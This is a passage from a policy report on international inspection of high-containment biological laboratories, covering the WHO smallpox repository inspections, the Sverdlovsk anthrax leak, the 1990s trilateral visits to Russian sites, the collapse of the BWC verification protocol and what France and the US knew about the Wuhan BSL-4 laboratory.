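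WHO used the same phrase about the CDC a year later. The CDC's "issues" ranged from hand sanitiser to filter maintenance, so a reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether a laboratory's problems are trivial or fairly serious. In 2019 WHO told the Assembly that successive inspections had found both laboratories up to international levels, which is reassuring but doesn't help anyone compare them.

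The reports can also be slow to appear. The report on the 2017 inspection of the CDC came out 11 months after the visit. The report on the May 2022 inspection, WHO (2024), has a 2024 reference number, and the next team arrived in May 2024.

### Pandemic, war and the US withdrawal

The inspections have continued through the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the US withdrawal from WHO, but with a long gap at VECTOR. The dates below come from WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*.

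| CDC | VECTOR |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | November–December 2009 |
| May 2012 | October 2012 |
| May 2015 | December 2014 |
| May 2017 | October 2016 |
| May 2019 | January–February 2019 |
| May 2022 | October 2023 |
| May 2024 | – |
| April–May 2026 | November 2025 |

WHO was supposed to visit VECTOR every two years, but after its visit in early 2019 it did not return for four years and eight months. WHO (2022) records that it rescheduled the inspections of both sites because of COVID-19, planned to visit VECTOR in December 2021, then moved that visit to 2022 so that inspectors would be available. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that WHO then postponed inspections in Russia for the Sputnik V vaccine, which were due on 7 March, and that it was having trouble with flights and credit cards. These problems may also have delayed the VECTOR visit, but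 WHO's list of inspections gives no reason.

WHO has now inspected VECTOR twice during the war. It also inspected the CDC about three months after the United States left the organisation. According to WHO's published summary, the inspectors found nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction, identified areas to strengthen and asked for an action plan. The US government admitted them even though it no longer belonged to the body whose resolution requires the inspections, which is the best evidence that the arrangement is robust.

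### The forgotten vials

In the summer of 2014, US Food and Drug Administration staff were clearing a storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move when they found vials, some of them labelled as smallpox virus. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s, according to The Washington Times (2014). The CDC's laboratory tested all 16 suspect vials and found smallpox DNA in six. All six contained virus that could still infect people, including one strain that was new to science.

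The CDC's director said that this "should never have happened" and that NIH would search its entire campus, according to ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014). Grens reported in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* that a later review found weaknesses in security but judged the response appropriate. After the tests, the CDC destroyed the vials in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

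The vials had sat there throughout the effort to collect or destroy the world's stocks, in a country that strongly supported eradication and held one of the two official stores. WHO's inspectors could not have found them, because they visit only the two declared sites. Even a thorough inspection of those sites gives no assurance about a stock that its owner has forgotten or is hiding. Once someone found the vials, though, the system worked well. There was an obvious place to send them, a laboratory equipped to test them, and an established procedure for destroying them in front of outside witnesses.

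### The explosion at VECTOR

On 16 September 2019, a gas cylinder exploded on the fifth floor of a six-storey building at VECTOR and started a fire. One person was injured. VECTOR said the room was under repair and contained no hazardous biological material, according to Fierce Biotech's *Blast rocks Russian lab that stores smallpox virus*. The Moscow Times quoted VECTOR as saying more broadly that no work with biological materials took place anywhere in the building. VECTOR and the mayor of Koltsovo said nothing dangerous had escaped.

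They may well have been right, since a gas explosion in a room under repair does not necessarily threaten a virus store. But other governments were hearing this from the laboratory and a local official, and VECTOR already had a reputation for secrecy. In 2004 one of its researchers had died after pricking herself with a needle carrying Ebola virus. WHO's inspectors could have checked the damage and reported to other governments, but they had last visited seven months before the explosion and did not return until four years after it. The Assembly mandates a visit every two years, whether or not there has been an accident.

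A laboratory can report a problem to WHO between inspections. When one of the CDC's two long-term stores of smallpox virus failed in April 2021, staff moved the samples to another freezer, repaired the store and returned them in August. The CDC informed WHO in writing, and WHO's advisory committee published an account of the episode. This is good practice, but it depends on the laboratory reporting its own faults.

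The limits of the mandate became clear again in October 2026, when a worker at an anti-plague institute in Siberia died. *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia Put The International Health Regulations to Test* (Patnaik, 2026) gives the cause as severe pneumonia. *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's health watchdog said there was no risk of an epidemic, while WHO and the United States pressed Moscow for more transparency. The same watchdog runs VECTOR, where it had received WHO's inspectors 11 months earlier, but the smallpox resolution gave the inspectors no right to visit the plague institute.

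### How poliovirus containment differs

Poliovirus is also the target of an eradication campaign, and WHO has certified two of its three wild types as eradicated. But vaccine manufacturers and research laboratories in many countries still need the virus, so WHO could not confine it to two sites.

Instead, each country that keeps the virus appoints a national authority to audit its own facilities against a common WHO standard. A facility moves through three certificates. The first confirms that it has a good reason to keep the virus and has committed to meeting the standard. The second is an interim certificate for a facility that does not yet fully meet the standard, and the third confirms full containment. An international commission of experts reviews the national authority's decisions before a certificate becomes valid.

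This system can cover many more sites than WHO's smallpox team could, and it uses inspectors whom governments already employ. A foreign government, though, has to rely mainly on the host country's own auditors. The international commission can ask whether an audit was thorough, but it learns about the facility largely from the auditors' report. The system is therefore weaker than the smallpox inspections but much stronger than ISO 35001, which is voluntary.

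### Why there is nothing similar for other BSL-4 laboratories

Having rules for a single virus helped in both cases. Everyone knows which laboratories the rules cover, and inspectors can ask specific questions, such as whether a disinfectant kills smallpox virus. BSL-4 laboratories handle many pathogens, and countries disagree on which ones need BSL-4.

A few teams could inspect every BSL-4 laboratory once every two years. Global BioLabs found 51 in operation, so this would take about 26 inspections a year. But the highest count of BSL-3 laboratories is roughly 3,500, which would require about 1,750 inspections a year on the same schedule. Only something like the polio system, with national auditors, could handle that many.

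The harder problem is that governments have little reason to agree to inspections. After smallpox was eradicated, any remaining stock of the virus threatened to undo what all countries had paid for, so keeping one required a justification. But no country needs the World Health Assembly's permission to keep Ebola virus or build a BSL-4 laboratory, so a government that refused inspectors would lose nothing it now has.

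The United States and Russia, though rivals, were also in the same position over smallpox. Both wanted to keep the virus and faced pressure to destroy it, and each could send observers to the other's inspection, so neither had to accept scrutiny that the other escaped. A scheme for BSL-4 laboratories would need a similar arrangement among the 27 countries that have or plan them, some of which also do biodefence work that they would not want a rival's observers to see. The Assembly has passed no resolution that would start such a scheme.

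## Attempts to inspect biological sites under the weapons treaty

The United States and Russia both admit WHO inspectors to their smallpox laboratories, but their attempt to check each other's sites for weapons work broke down within a few years. A later plan for inspections under the BWC failed before any took place. Suspicion of the Soviet Union had been growing since 1979, when an outbreak in a Soviet city killed dozens of people. Foreign scientists had to wait 13 years to investigate the outbreak at the site.

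### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People can catch it by eating infected meat, through the skin or by breathing in spores, but not from each other. Soviet journals reported in 1980 that the victims had eaten or handled meat from sick animals. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, US officials blamed an accident at a military plant that was mass-producing the bacterium. If they were right, the Soviet Union was violating the BWC, which had come into force four years earlier.

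The Soviet story was partly true. Sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax, and the authorities burned uninspected meat at road checkpoints. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the CIA on the outbreak, looked up the villages named in a Soviet veterinary article. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls noticing that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought at the time that the line might just follow a highway.

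Meselson kept asking the Soviet government to let independent scientists into the city. In 1986 he was instead invited to Moscow to talk to four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in 1988 and reported that 79 people had fallen ill from eating meat and 17 through the skin, and that 64 had died. Meselson and three colleagues who attended the meetings found this account plausible but wanted more evidence about the patients and the autopsies. Their judgement was fair given what they had seen, but the doctors' account was wrong. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could check the doctors' testimony or totals against records.

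From 1990, Russian newspapers interviewed local doctors who doubted the meat story. In May 1992 one of the newspapers quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin gave no details. The chairman of the committee he had created to oversee biological disarmament then said he doubted that the infection came from the military site, leaving other governments with two contradictory answers from Moscow.

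### How scientists traced the source

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced together a list of patients from other sources. They compared the government's list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate the families, with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and lists from hospitals. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives, mainly to find out where each patient had been before falling ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documents 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

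Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace were both known, 60 had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April within a narrow strip about 4 km long. The strip ran from Compound 19, a military microbiology site, to the southern edge of the city. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

The team narrowed down the date using five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes for military reservists inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records show that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed wind from that direction. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April.

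The chairman of Yeltsin's committee had objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound. The team answered that a cloud widens as it drifts. In their model, the dose along its centre fell 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only fourfold. They could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. The evidence for a leak is still very strong, because the weather records and the families' accounts came from independent sources and were consistent with each other.

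The study showed where the spores came from, but not why they escaped or what Compound 19 was doing with them. The team estimated that the leak released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. Officials at the site said they had been working on a vaccine. Infection Control Today, drawing partly on accounts by Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, attributes the leak to a faulty filter at a spore production plant. If that is right, a competent safety inspector might have caught the fault that led to at least 66 deaths.

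### The visits of 1991 to 1994

Foreign inspectors got into Soviet laboratories because Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director in the secret Soviet weapons programme, defected to Britain in late 1989. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes what followed. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits, so he knew the subject unusually well, though he saw it from one side.

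The American and British leaders confronted the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, with Pasechnik's information. In 1990 Gorbachev invited their experts to visit sites belonging to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that served as cover for weapons research. The governments then had to agree on team size, vaccinations, recording, the length of each visit and the boundaries of each site. This took so long that the Soviet hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

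After a first exchange of visits, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia formalized the arrangement in September 1992. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. Visitors would normally give 24 hours' notice.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | US and UK | Biopreparat institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
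| December 1991 | Soviet Union | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and a vaccine contractor at Swiftwater, all in the US |
| October 1993 | US and UK | A veterinary virus institute at Pokrov and a plant at Berdsk |
| January 1994 | US and UK | A plant at Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russia | Two Pfizer sites and the Plum Island animal disease centre, all in the US |
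| March 1994 | Russia | Evans Medical in Liverpool, UK |

The Soviet hosts refused access to some rooms and gave unconvincing explanations of others. At Obolensk in 1991, they cited quarantine rules to keep visitors out of the plague laboratories and aerosol test chambers. In Leningrad, they described milling machines as equipment for grinding salt.

At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The institute there, now called VECTOR, was not yet approved to store smallpox in 1991, so WHO's inspectors had no reason to visit it.

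In 1993 and 1994 the main argument was over what counted as a site. The visitors could choose only four sites in a round, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations. Russia insisted on defining sites by their legal boundaries, so the visitors could inspect a neighbouring organisation only if they gave up a visit somewhere else. Russia never let them into its military biological sites, which Kelly considered the core of the programme.

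Russia also ran its own investigation of the Leningrad institute, on Yeltsin's orders, and invited American and British observers. According to Kelly, the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The Russian commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time.

### Commercial secrets, reciprocity and the end of the visits

Pfizer feared that the return visits to the United States would expose its trade secrets, and it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company's commercial interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. He believed the industry's hostility contributed to the US rejection of wider inspections in 2001.

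Evans Medical in Liverpool coped much better. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, when in fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With advisers from two government ministries present, the company gave the visitors the access they asked for and satisfied Kelly, at least, that it had never done banned work. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company can protect its secrets during an inspection if it gets expert help.

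Reciprocity was a harder problem. Gorbachev's original invitation had no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected return visits. The return visits probably helped them persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit visitors, and also gave Moscow a chance to make accusations of its own. At Pine Bluff, the Soviet team saw derelict weapons-filling lines from the programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the Americans were keeping the programme in reserve. Equal numbers of visits also made little sense because Russia had many more suspect sites.

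By 1994 the governments were spending their time on rules for future visits, especially to military sites. The draft rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives. The United States and the United Kingdom gave Russia confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes. Russia's account, in October 1994, fell well short of what the US and UK expected. The three governments met once more, in 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state, who did not reply.

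Kelly blamed a lack of collective resolve. The United States and Britain had other business with Russia that looked more likely to succeed, and keeping up pressure over biological sites was politically difficult. Planned joint defence research and long-term exchanges of scientists, which might have given Russia more reason to cooperate, never began.

At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visiting teams found signs of past weapons work, such as aerosol chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Russia dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, although Kelly was unsure how far the visits were responsible. But the teams knew where to look and which answers to doubt because two defectors, Pasechnik and later Alibek, had told them, and a government with no defector would have learned far less. Other countries learned little even from the visits that went well, because the teams reported only to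 the US and British governments, and their reports were still classified in 2002.

### The inspection protocol

While the three-way talks were failing, the BWC's members were negotiating inspections that would apply to all of them. From 1995 their Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long, with many brackets marking disagreements. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

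Under Tóth's text, each country would have declared its most relevant sites and activities, including biodefence programmes and work with listed pathogens. Inspectors from a new international organisation would have made routine "transparency visits" to a random sample of the declared sites. They could also have visited sites to clear up questions about a declaration. A member that suspected another of a violation could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or an unusual outbreak, such as the one at Sverdlovsk.

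Supporters wanted routine visits to make a government that was considering a weapons programme less certain that it could keep the programme hidden, though they did not expect such a visit to uncover a secret weapon. A government that left a site out of its declaration, for example, would have risked having to explain the omission if an investigation later found the site.

### Why the United States rejected it

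On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government would not support the text "even with changes". The State Department published the full speech in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (International Information Programs, 2001).

Mahley argued mainly by comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. A limited number of easily recognised plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so countries can declare them all, and an undeclared one looks suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that these changed often. The list of sites would therefore be almost random, inspectors would visit only a random sample of it, and most visits would be in countries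 that were unlikely to cheat.

He thought stricter inspections would not have solved this. The US government had considered the most intrusive visits physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

He also argued that inspections would expose secrets. A drug factory's capacity reveals how much the company expects to sell, and its equipment layout may reveal why the factory is more efficient than its rivals. The protocol let companies hide such things from visitors, but a company that used this right often might look guilty. A full declaration of biodefence work could likewise show an enemy what the country was, or wasn't, prepared for.

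The worry about biodefence was practical. In September 2001, The New York Times reported on American biodefence research that came close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said the United States had left this work out of its yearly declarations under the treaty.

Finally, some countries wanted the protocol to end the export controls that restricted their access to biotechnology. Mahley called this unacceptable. He quoted a delegation that also wanted all protection for commercial secrets removed from the text. This dispute might have prevented consensus even if the United States had accepted Tóth's compromise.

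### What its defenders replied

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had just endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. In 1999 the United States had joined other NATO members in calling for a protocol with "effective verification measures". The three British academics also found that the United States had submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 78 from South Africa. They took this as a sign that Washington had not tried very hard to improve the text. This is weak evidence, because a country can object just as firmly in speeches, and Mahley said the United States had been doing so since 1995.

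Their main argument was that nobody should judge inspections in isolation. They described a "web of deterrence" made up of the treaty, controls on dangerous pathogens, defences such as vaccines, and the threat of punishment. No part is enough alone, but each makes a weapons programme less attractive.

Mahley asked whether inspectors would catch a violator, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked whether a potential violator would feel safe from discovery. They disagreed largely about how much a small chance of discovery deters a government, and neither side had good evidence. At a congressional hearing that July, the American diplomat James Leonard accepted that the protocol had clear flaws but thought the United States would be safer with it (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

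Mahley was probably right that random visits would rarely expose a well-hidden programme. In Russia, even experienced teams with inside information could not get a full picture. But his argument was weaker against investigations of outbreaks, which do not require a complete list of sites. At Sverdlovsk, scientists with access to patients and families found the source even after 13 years and without the hospital records.

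The United States seemed to accept part of this. At a BWC conference later in 2001, it proposed international investigations of suspicious outbreaks, but the country under investigation would control the area, and the investigators would have no right to inspect suspect facilities. The European Union wanted the investigations to cover facilities too. Under the American proposal, the KGB could still have confiscated the hospital records and kept investigators out of Compound 19.

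Members never settled the question. Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed yearly meetings in return for closing down the Ad Hoc Group. According to Rissanen, many delegates thought the Americans were trying to wreck the conference. It was suspended for 11 months.

### Why a weapons inspection does not certify safety

The visits in Russia and the planned protocol were both meant to detect weapons programmes. A laboratory with worn filters and badly trained staff could have passed either kind of check, as long as its work was peaceful. A weapons plant might be very well contained, and the American and British teams in Russia treated high containment as a warning sign because it was more than the sites' stated work required. A biosafety inspector might have approved of the same containment.

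Inspectors checking a laboratory's safety can't entirely avoid the subject of weapons, because the right precautions depend on what people do with a pathogen. An inspector who wants to know whether a laboratory handles anthrax safely has to ask how much the laboratory grows, in what form, and whether it ever turns the spores into an aerosol. Whether the BWC bans work on a pathogen depends on the work's purpose, so the answers are also evidence about whether the country is obeying the treaty.

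Governments with secret biological programmes have a reason to conceal accidents as well as weapons. The Soviet Union could hardly have reported a faulty filter at Compound 19 without facing questions about what the filter was meant to contain. A country with a legitimate but secret biodefence programme has a milder version of the same problem.

Safety rules can also be an excuse for refusing access. The visitors to Obolensk did not believe the quarantine story, but plague laboratories do need strict entry rules, and an outsider can't easily prove that a given rule is a pretext. WHO's smallpox inspectors avoid this problem at the CDC by visiting during the laboratory's yearly shutdown. They also already know what the laboratory is for, because WHO approves its projects.

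Some of Mahley's objections would be much weaker against an inspection scheme limited to safety. Nobody can list every building that might produce a weapon, but BSL-4 laboratories are few and specialised. Inspectors would need filter tests, training records and incident reports more than the production figures that companies guard.

Most BSL-4 laboratories are not military. King's College London identified the owners of 66 of the laboratories on its list, which includes planned ones. Governments run 41 of them for public health, and only 13 are mainly for defence. King's recommends that laboratories review each other's safety practices, and that an international system audit them against ISO 35001. This system would build on existing biosafety organisations rather than the BWC. The 13 defence laboratories would be the hardest to include, and they probably worry rival governments most.

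### Verification talks since 2022

*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), divides the existing ways of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention into legally binding, politically binding and voluntary ones. It describes verification as a fourth layer that members have never managed to add.

In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to try again and set up a working group. It covers seven topics, from confidence-building measures to compliance and verification, and should report to the treaty's next major review conference in 2027. A draft of its report in late 2025 proposed another group, which would develop verification measures and might make some of them legally binding. Even if members accepted this, they would only have agreed to start negotiating. They failed to finish the report that December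 and scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026.

The United States unexpectedly changed its tone on 23 September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia, after years of accusing the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

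Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be, but none expects it to solve the verification problem by itself. Peaceful and military work use much of the same equipment, and some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible. He saw the speech mainly as a political opening, since American officials had been unenthusiastic about verification for decades. He suggested starting modestly, for example with American AI tools that help poorer countries prepare their yearly declarations.

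The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, is more sceptical. The United States published no plan after the speech and submitted no paper to the working group. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, described some possible uses of AI, including filling in declarations, flagging worrying research, detecting incidents early and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, which did not mention AI.

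Many officials never read other countries' declarations, and software could help by comparing every declaration with published research and pointing out gaps. But the main obstacle in Russia was access, and no software can examine a room that the host keeps locked or a hospital record that the KGB has taken. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data. When a campaigner at the Geneva event asked how the United States would maintain confidence in AI-assisted verification, the speakers avoided the question.

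The working group made some progress in August 2026, mostly on a system for reviewing new science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members remained far apart on controls over transfers of biological materials and technology, which had also divided them in 2001. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. He reminded members that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

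## What France and the United States knew about the Wuhan laboratory before 2020

Three years after the BWC's members failed to agree on inspections, France signed an agreement to help China build a BSL-4 laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV). China would bring its safety rules closer to French and international ones, and scientists from both countries would work together at the laboratory. The agreement gave France a closer view of a foreign high-containment laboratory than most governments get, at least during construction. American officials visited in 2017 and 2018 and reported a shortage of trained staff. But once the laboratory opened, neither France nor the United States had a reliable way to find out how safely people worked there.

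### The 2004 agreement

The project began as a response to SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 and affected China most. The French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, visited Beijing during the epidemic and offered to cooperate against future epidemics. The two countries signed the main agreement on 9 October 2004.

*The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, an investigation by Laske and Massey for the French news site Mediapart, gives the fullest account of the French side. China promised to strengthen its laws on holding, moving and importing dangerous pathogens, and to keep an inventory of virus strains subject to inspection. In a 2006 addendum, France and China agreed that the Chinese standards for the laboratory needed to match international norms. A joint steering committee was supposed to help choose the research programmes and review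 them every year.

On paper, France had secured much of what competence assurance requires, including a standard and some access to evidence. But it had no way to respond if China did not comply. One civil servant recalled asking what France would do in that case, and said managers admitted that they had "nothing to put on the table".

Defence officials and the foreign intelligence service opposed the project, mainly because they feared that the Chinese army would use the laboratory or copy it. A senior official told Laske and Massey that most of the experts also thought France would not be able to monitor the laboratory at all. The officials who described these objections spoke anonymously in 2020, when having warned against the project reflected well on them, so they may remember the objections as somewhat clearer than they were.

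A foreign ministry note from early 2010 is better evidence, because hindsight could not have shaped it. It summarises complaints from Alain Mérieux, the businessman who co-chaired the steering committee and was the project's main French champion. He was frustrated by delays and blamed French incompetence. He said French agencies had sent China documents approved by people with no recognised expertise, and had not finished analysing China's own biosafety documents. He warned that opening the laboratory in these conditions risked a "serious biological accident". The ministry official who wrote the note largely agreed with him. In response, the government put a senior civil servant in charge of coordination and continued with the project.

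Another civil servant, who had worked on the Chinese standards, said that most of them were compulsory but that the French did not know who would enforce them or what the penalties were. Better coordination could not solve this problem.

### What France could see, and until when

France could observe the Wuhan laboratory most closely while it was being built. The Lyon architects who had designed France's BSL-4 laboratory in that city also designed the one in Wuhan, and a French firm installed the containment systems. A Chinese company did the main building work from 2011 to January 2015.

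From 2012 to 2017 the French embassy also employed a biosafety expert, Gabriel Gras, who supervised the laboratory's construction and accreditation. He visited once or twice a month, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021). Gras later told the South China Morning Post that he had "no doubt" about the laboratory's safety and would not feel in danger working there (Power, in *‘0 per cent’ chance*). Few outsiders knew the building as well, but he was partly judging his own work, and his posting ended in the year the laboratory opened.

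The Lyon laboratory trained six Chinese researchers in 2009 and three more in 2015 and 2016, each for three weeks. These nine could teach others, but three weeks is a short introduction to work that nobody in China had done before.

China's national accreditation body approved the laboratory in January 2017. From then on, any judgement that the laboratory was safe to run was a Chinese one. The steering committee had already held its last meeting, in June 2016.

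France still kept expanding its public promises. At the opening ceremony on 23 February 2017, the French prime minister offered joint research programmes, a million euros a year for five years, and technical help to keep improving the laboratory's safety (Cazeneuve (2017), in *Discours de M. Bernard Cazeneuve, Premier ministre à la cérémonie d’accréditation*). About 50 French scientists were due to take part, but Laske and Massey found that none were working at the laboratory by the spring of 2020.

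Some smaller plans did lead to signed agreements. In November 2017 the Institut Pasteur, a French research foundation, signed one with Chinese and French partners for a research group linked to the Wuhan laboratory, with a budget of 150,000 euros a year. The group was to be based in Shanghai, and a senior figure at the Institut Pasteur told Laske and Massey that the institute never knew what went on in the Wuhan laboratory after the handover.

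Hervé Raoul, the director of the Lyon laboratory, had visited the Wuhan laboratory several times but never saw it in operation. He had also agreed to join a scientific council at the WIV, but as far as he knew, the council never met.

France kept some contact with the laboratory. In May 2020 the member of parliament Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, in *Accord franco-chinois du 9 octobre 2004*, asked the French government whether the laboratory met two ISO standards named in the agreement, and how safe it was. The government replied in January 2021 that a French technical expert had been attached to the WIV since 2017 to help it reach those standards. This is more contact than Laske and Massey's account suggests. But the expert was there to advise, and the government did not say whether the laboratory had met the standards or whether anyone had audited it. Neither standard is specific to biosafety.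 ISO 9001 covers quality management, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories.

France could inspect the building while it was empty, but could no longer see most of what happened there once people began working with pathogens. Raoul had understood that this was the risky stage, and in 2017 he said the laboratory should start with less dangerous pathogens because a containment failure could do so much damage.

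It is less clear whose fault this was. Roselyne Bachelot, a former French health minister, said she did not know whether China had shut the French out or France had lost interest. France's health and defence authorities refused repeated Chinese requests for virus strains from Lyon. Yves Lévy, who replaced Mérieux as co-chair, refused new technical support because France could no longer monitor the laboratory. These refusals were reasonable precautions and the only penalties France could impose, but each also removed a reason for French experts to be in the laboratory.

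### The American visits

The United States had no agreement like France's, but it had a scientific interest in the WIV because the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had helped fund the WIV's research on bat coronaviruses.

Ping Chen, who ran NIAID's office in China, toured the new laboratory on 24 October 2017 and described the visit in *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*. ("P4" is another name for BSL-4.) The building had four floors, with water treatment at the bottom, air filters at the top, and three laboratories, animal rooms and a virus store on the second floor. A trained technician showed her round and said the staff had to learn everything from zero because theirs was the first laboratory of its kind in the country. They relied on colleagues who had worked in BSL-4 laboratories abroad to teach the others.

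Chen concluded from this conversation that the laboratory needed help with training, and she thought it would welcome support from NIAID. She understood that the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, which has its own BSL-4 laboratory, had already trained some of the Wuhan staff. She did not report seeing any unsafe practices, but she probably would not have seen any on a guided tour.

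American diplomats did not have automatic access to the WIV. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know found a December 2017 cable in which diplomats reported that the institute had cancelled a meeting to prepare for a visit by the US consul general. The consul general visited the institute on 27 March 2018.

### What the 2018 cables said

The embassy sent the first of two much-quoted cables to Washington on 19 January 2018. Chen later told a colleague that about half of the cable came from her summary, according to a letter by Republican senators Johnson and Paul (2021). The State Department released the cable in July 2020, with passages blacked out, after The Washington Post sued for it.

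The released text of the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018) is three pages long and mostly explains why the laboratory was not getting more done. The diplomats reported a "serious shortage" of the trained technicians and investigators needed to operate it safely, and said scientists could not tell how the health authorities decided which viruses they could study. For example, the WIV had permission to work on Ebola virus, but the government would not let it import any. They added that more help from the United States and international organisations would be welcome, because staff were writing operating procedures and training courses for the first time in China.

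The last part is about bat coronaviruses. WIV researchers had shown that some SARS-like bat viruses could attach to ACE2, the protein the SARS virus uses to enter human cells. The diplomats took this as a reason to keep monitoring bat viruses and studying how they reach people.

The consulate in Wuhan sent the second cable in April 2018, after the March visit. The cable again mentioned the shortage of trained staff, this time as an opportunity to exchange experts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. It also quoted a French official who said that French experts had given the laboratory guidance and biosafety training and would continue to do so (CNN (2020)). Chen had written that the French laboratory provided no training in operations. It is hard to know which account to believe, because Chen relied mainly on one technician and the consulate on an official with a project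 to defend.

Most people first heard of the cables in April 2020 from a Washington Post column, *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (Rogin, 2020). The table compares the column with the released text of the January cable.

| Rogin's column | Released text |
|---|---|
| Officials sent warnings about inadequate safety at the laboratory | Too few trained people to operate the laboratory safely, which "limited" its productivity |
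| The laboratory's work on bat coronaviruses risked a new SARS-like pandemic | Bat coronaviruses could infect people, so studying them was "critical" to predicting and preventing outbreaks |
| The United States should help, mainly because the research was important but dangerous | More help with procedures and training would be welcome |

The second row matters most. The diplomats thought the danger came from the bats and that the research was part of the defence against it, whereas Rogin thought the danger came from the research. The released text mentions no accident, infected worker, faulty equipment or broken rule.

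The blacked-out passages could be more alarming than the released text. One is a comment at the end of the summary, and another follows the discussion of bat viruses. The State Department withheld both under an exemption that protects internal deliberations. Rogin had a fuller copy, since he quoted words the department later removed. But he quoted no passage that supports his stronger reading, and relied instead on unnamed officials, one of whom called the cable "a warning shot".

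Chen's report has had similar treatment. Senator Ron Johnson's staff were eventually allowed to read it with fewer redactions and copied it out by hand. The report describes a need for training, but Johnson (2023), in a letter to the health department, presented it as confirmation that officials knew of "safety issues" at the WIV as early as October 2017.

In early 2018, the cables gave the US government second-hand but credible information that the new laboratory was short of trained staff and that people there wanted help. This was reason for concern, because a BSL-4 laboratory without enough trained people has a safety problem even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

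### Why nobody followed up

That information raised fairly simple questions about how many people the laboratory had trained, to what standard, and whether it limited its work until it had enough trained staff. No procedure obliged the WIV or the Chinese government to answer them.

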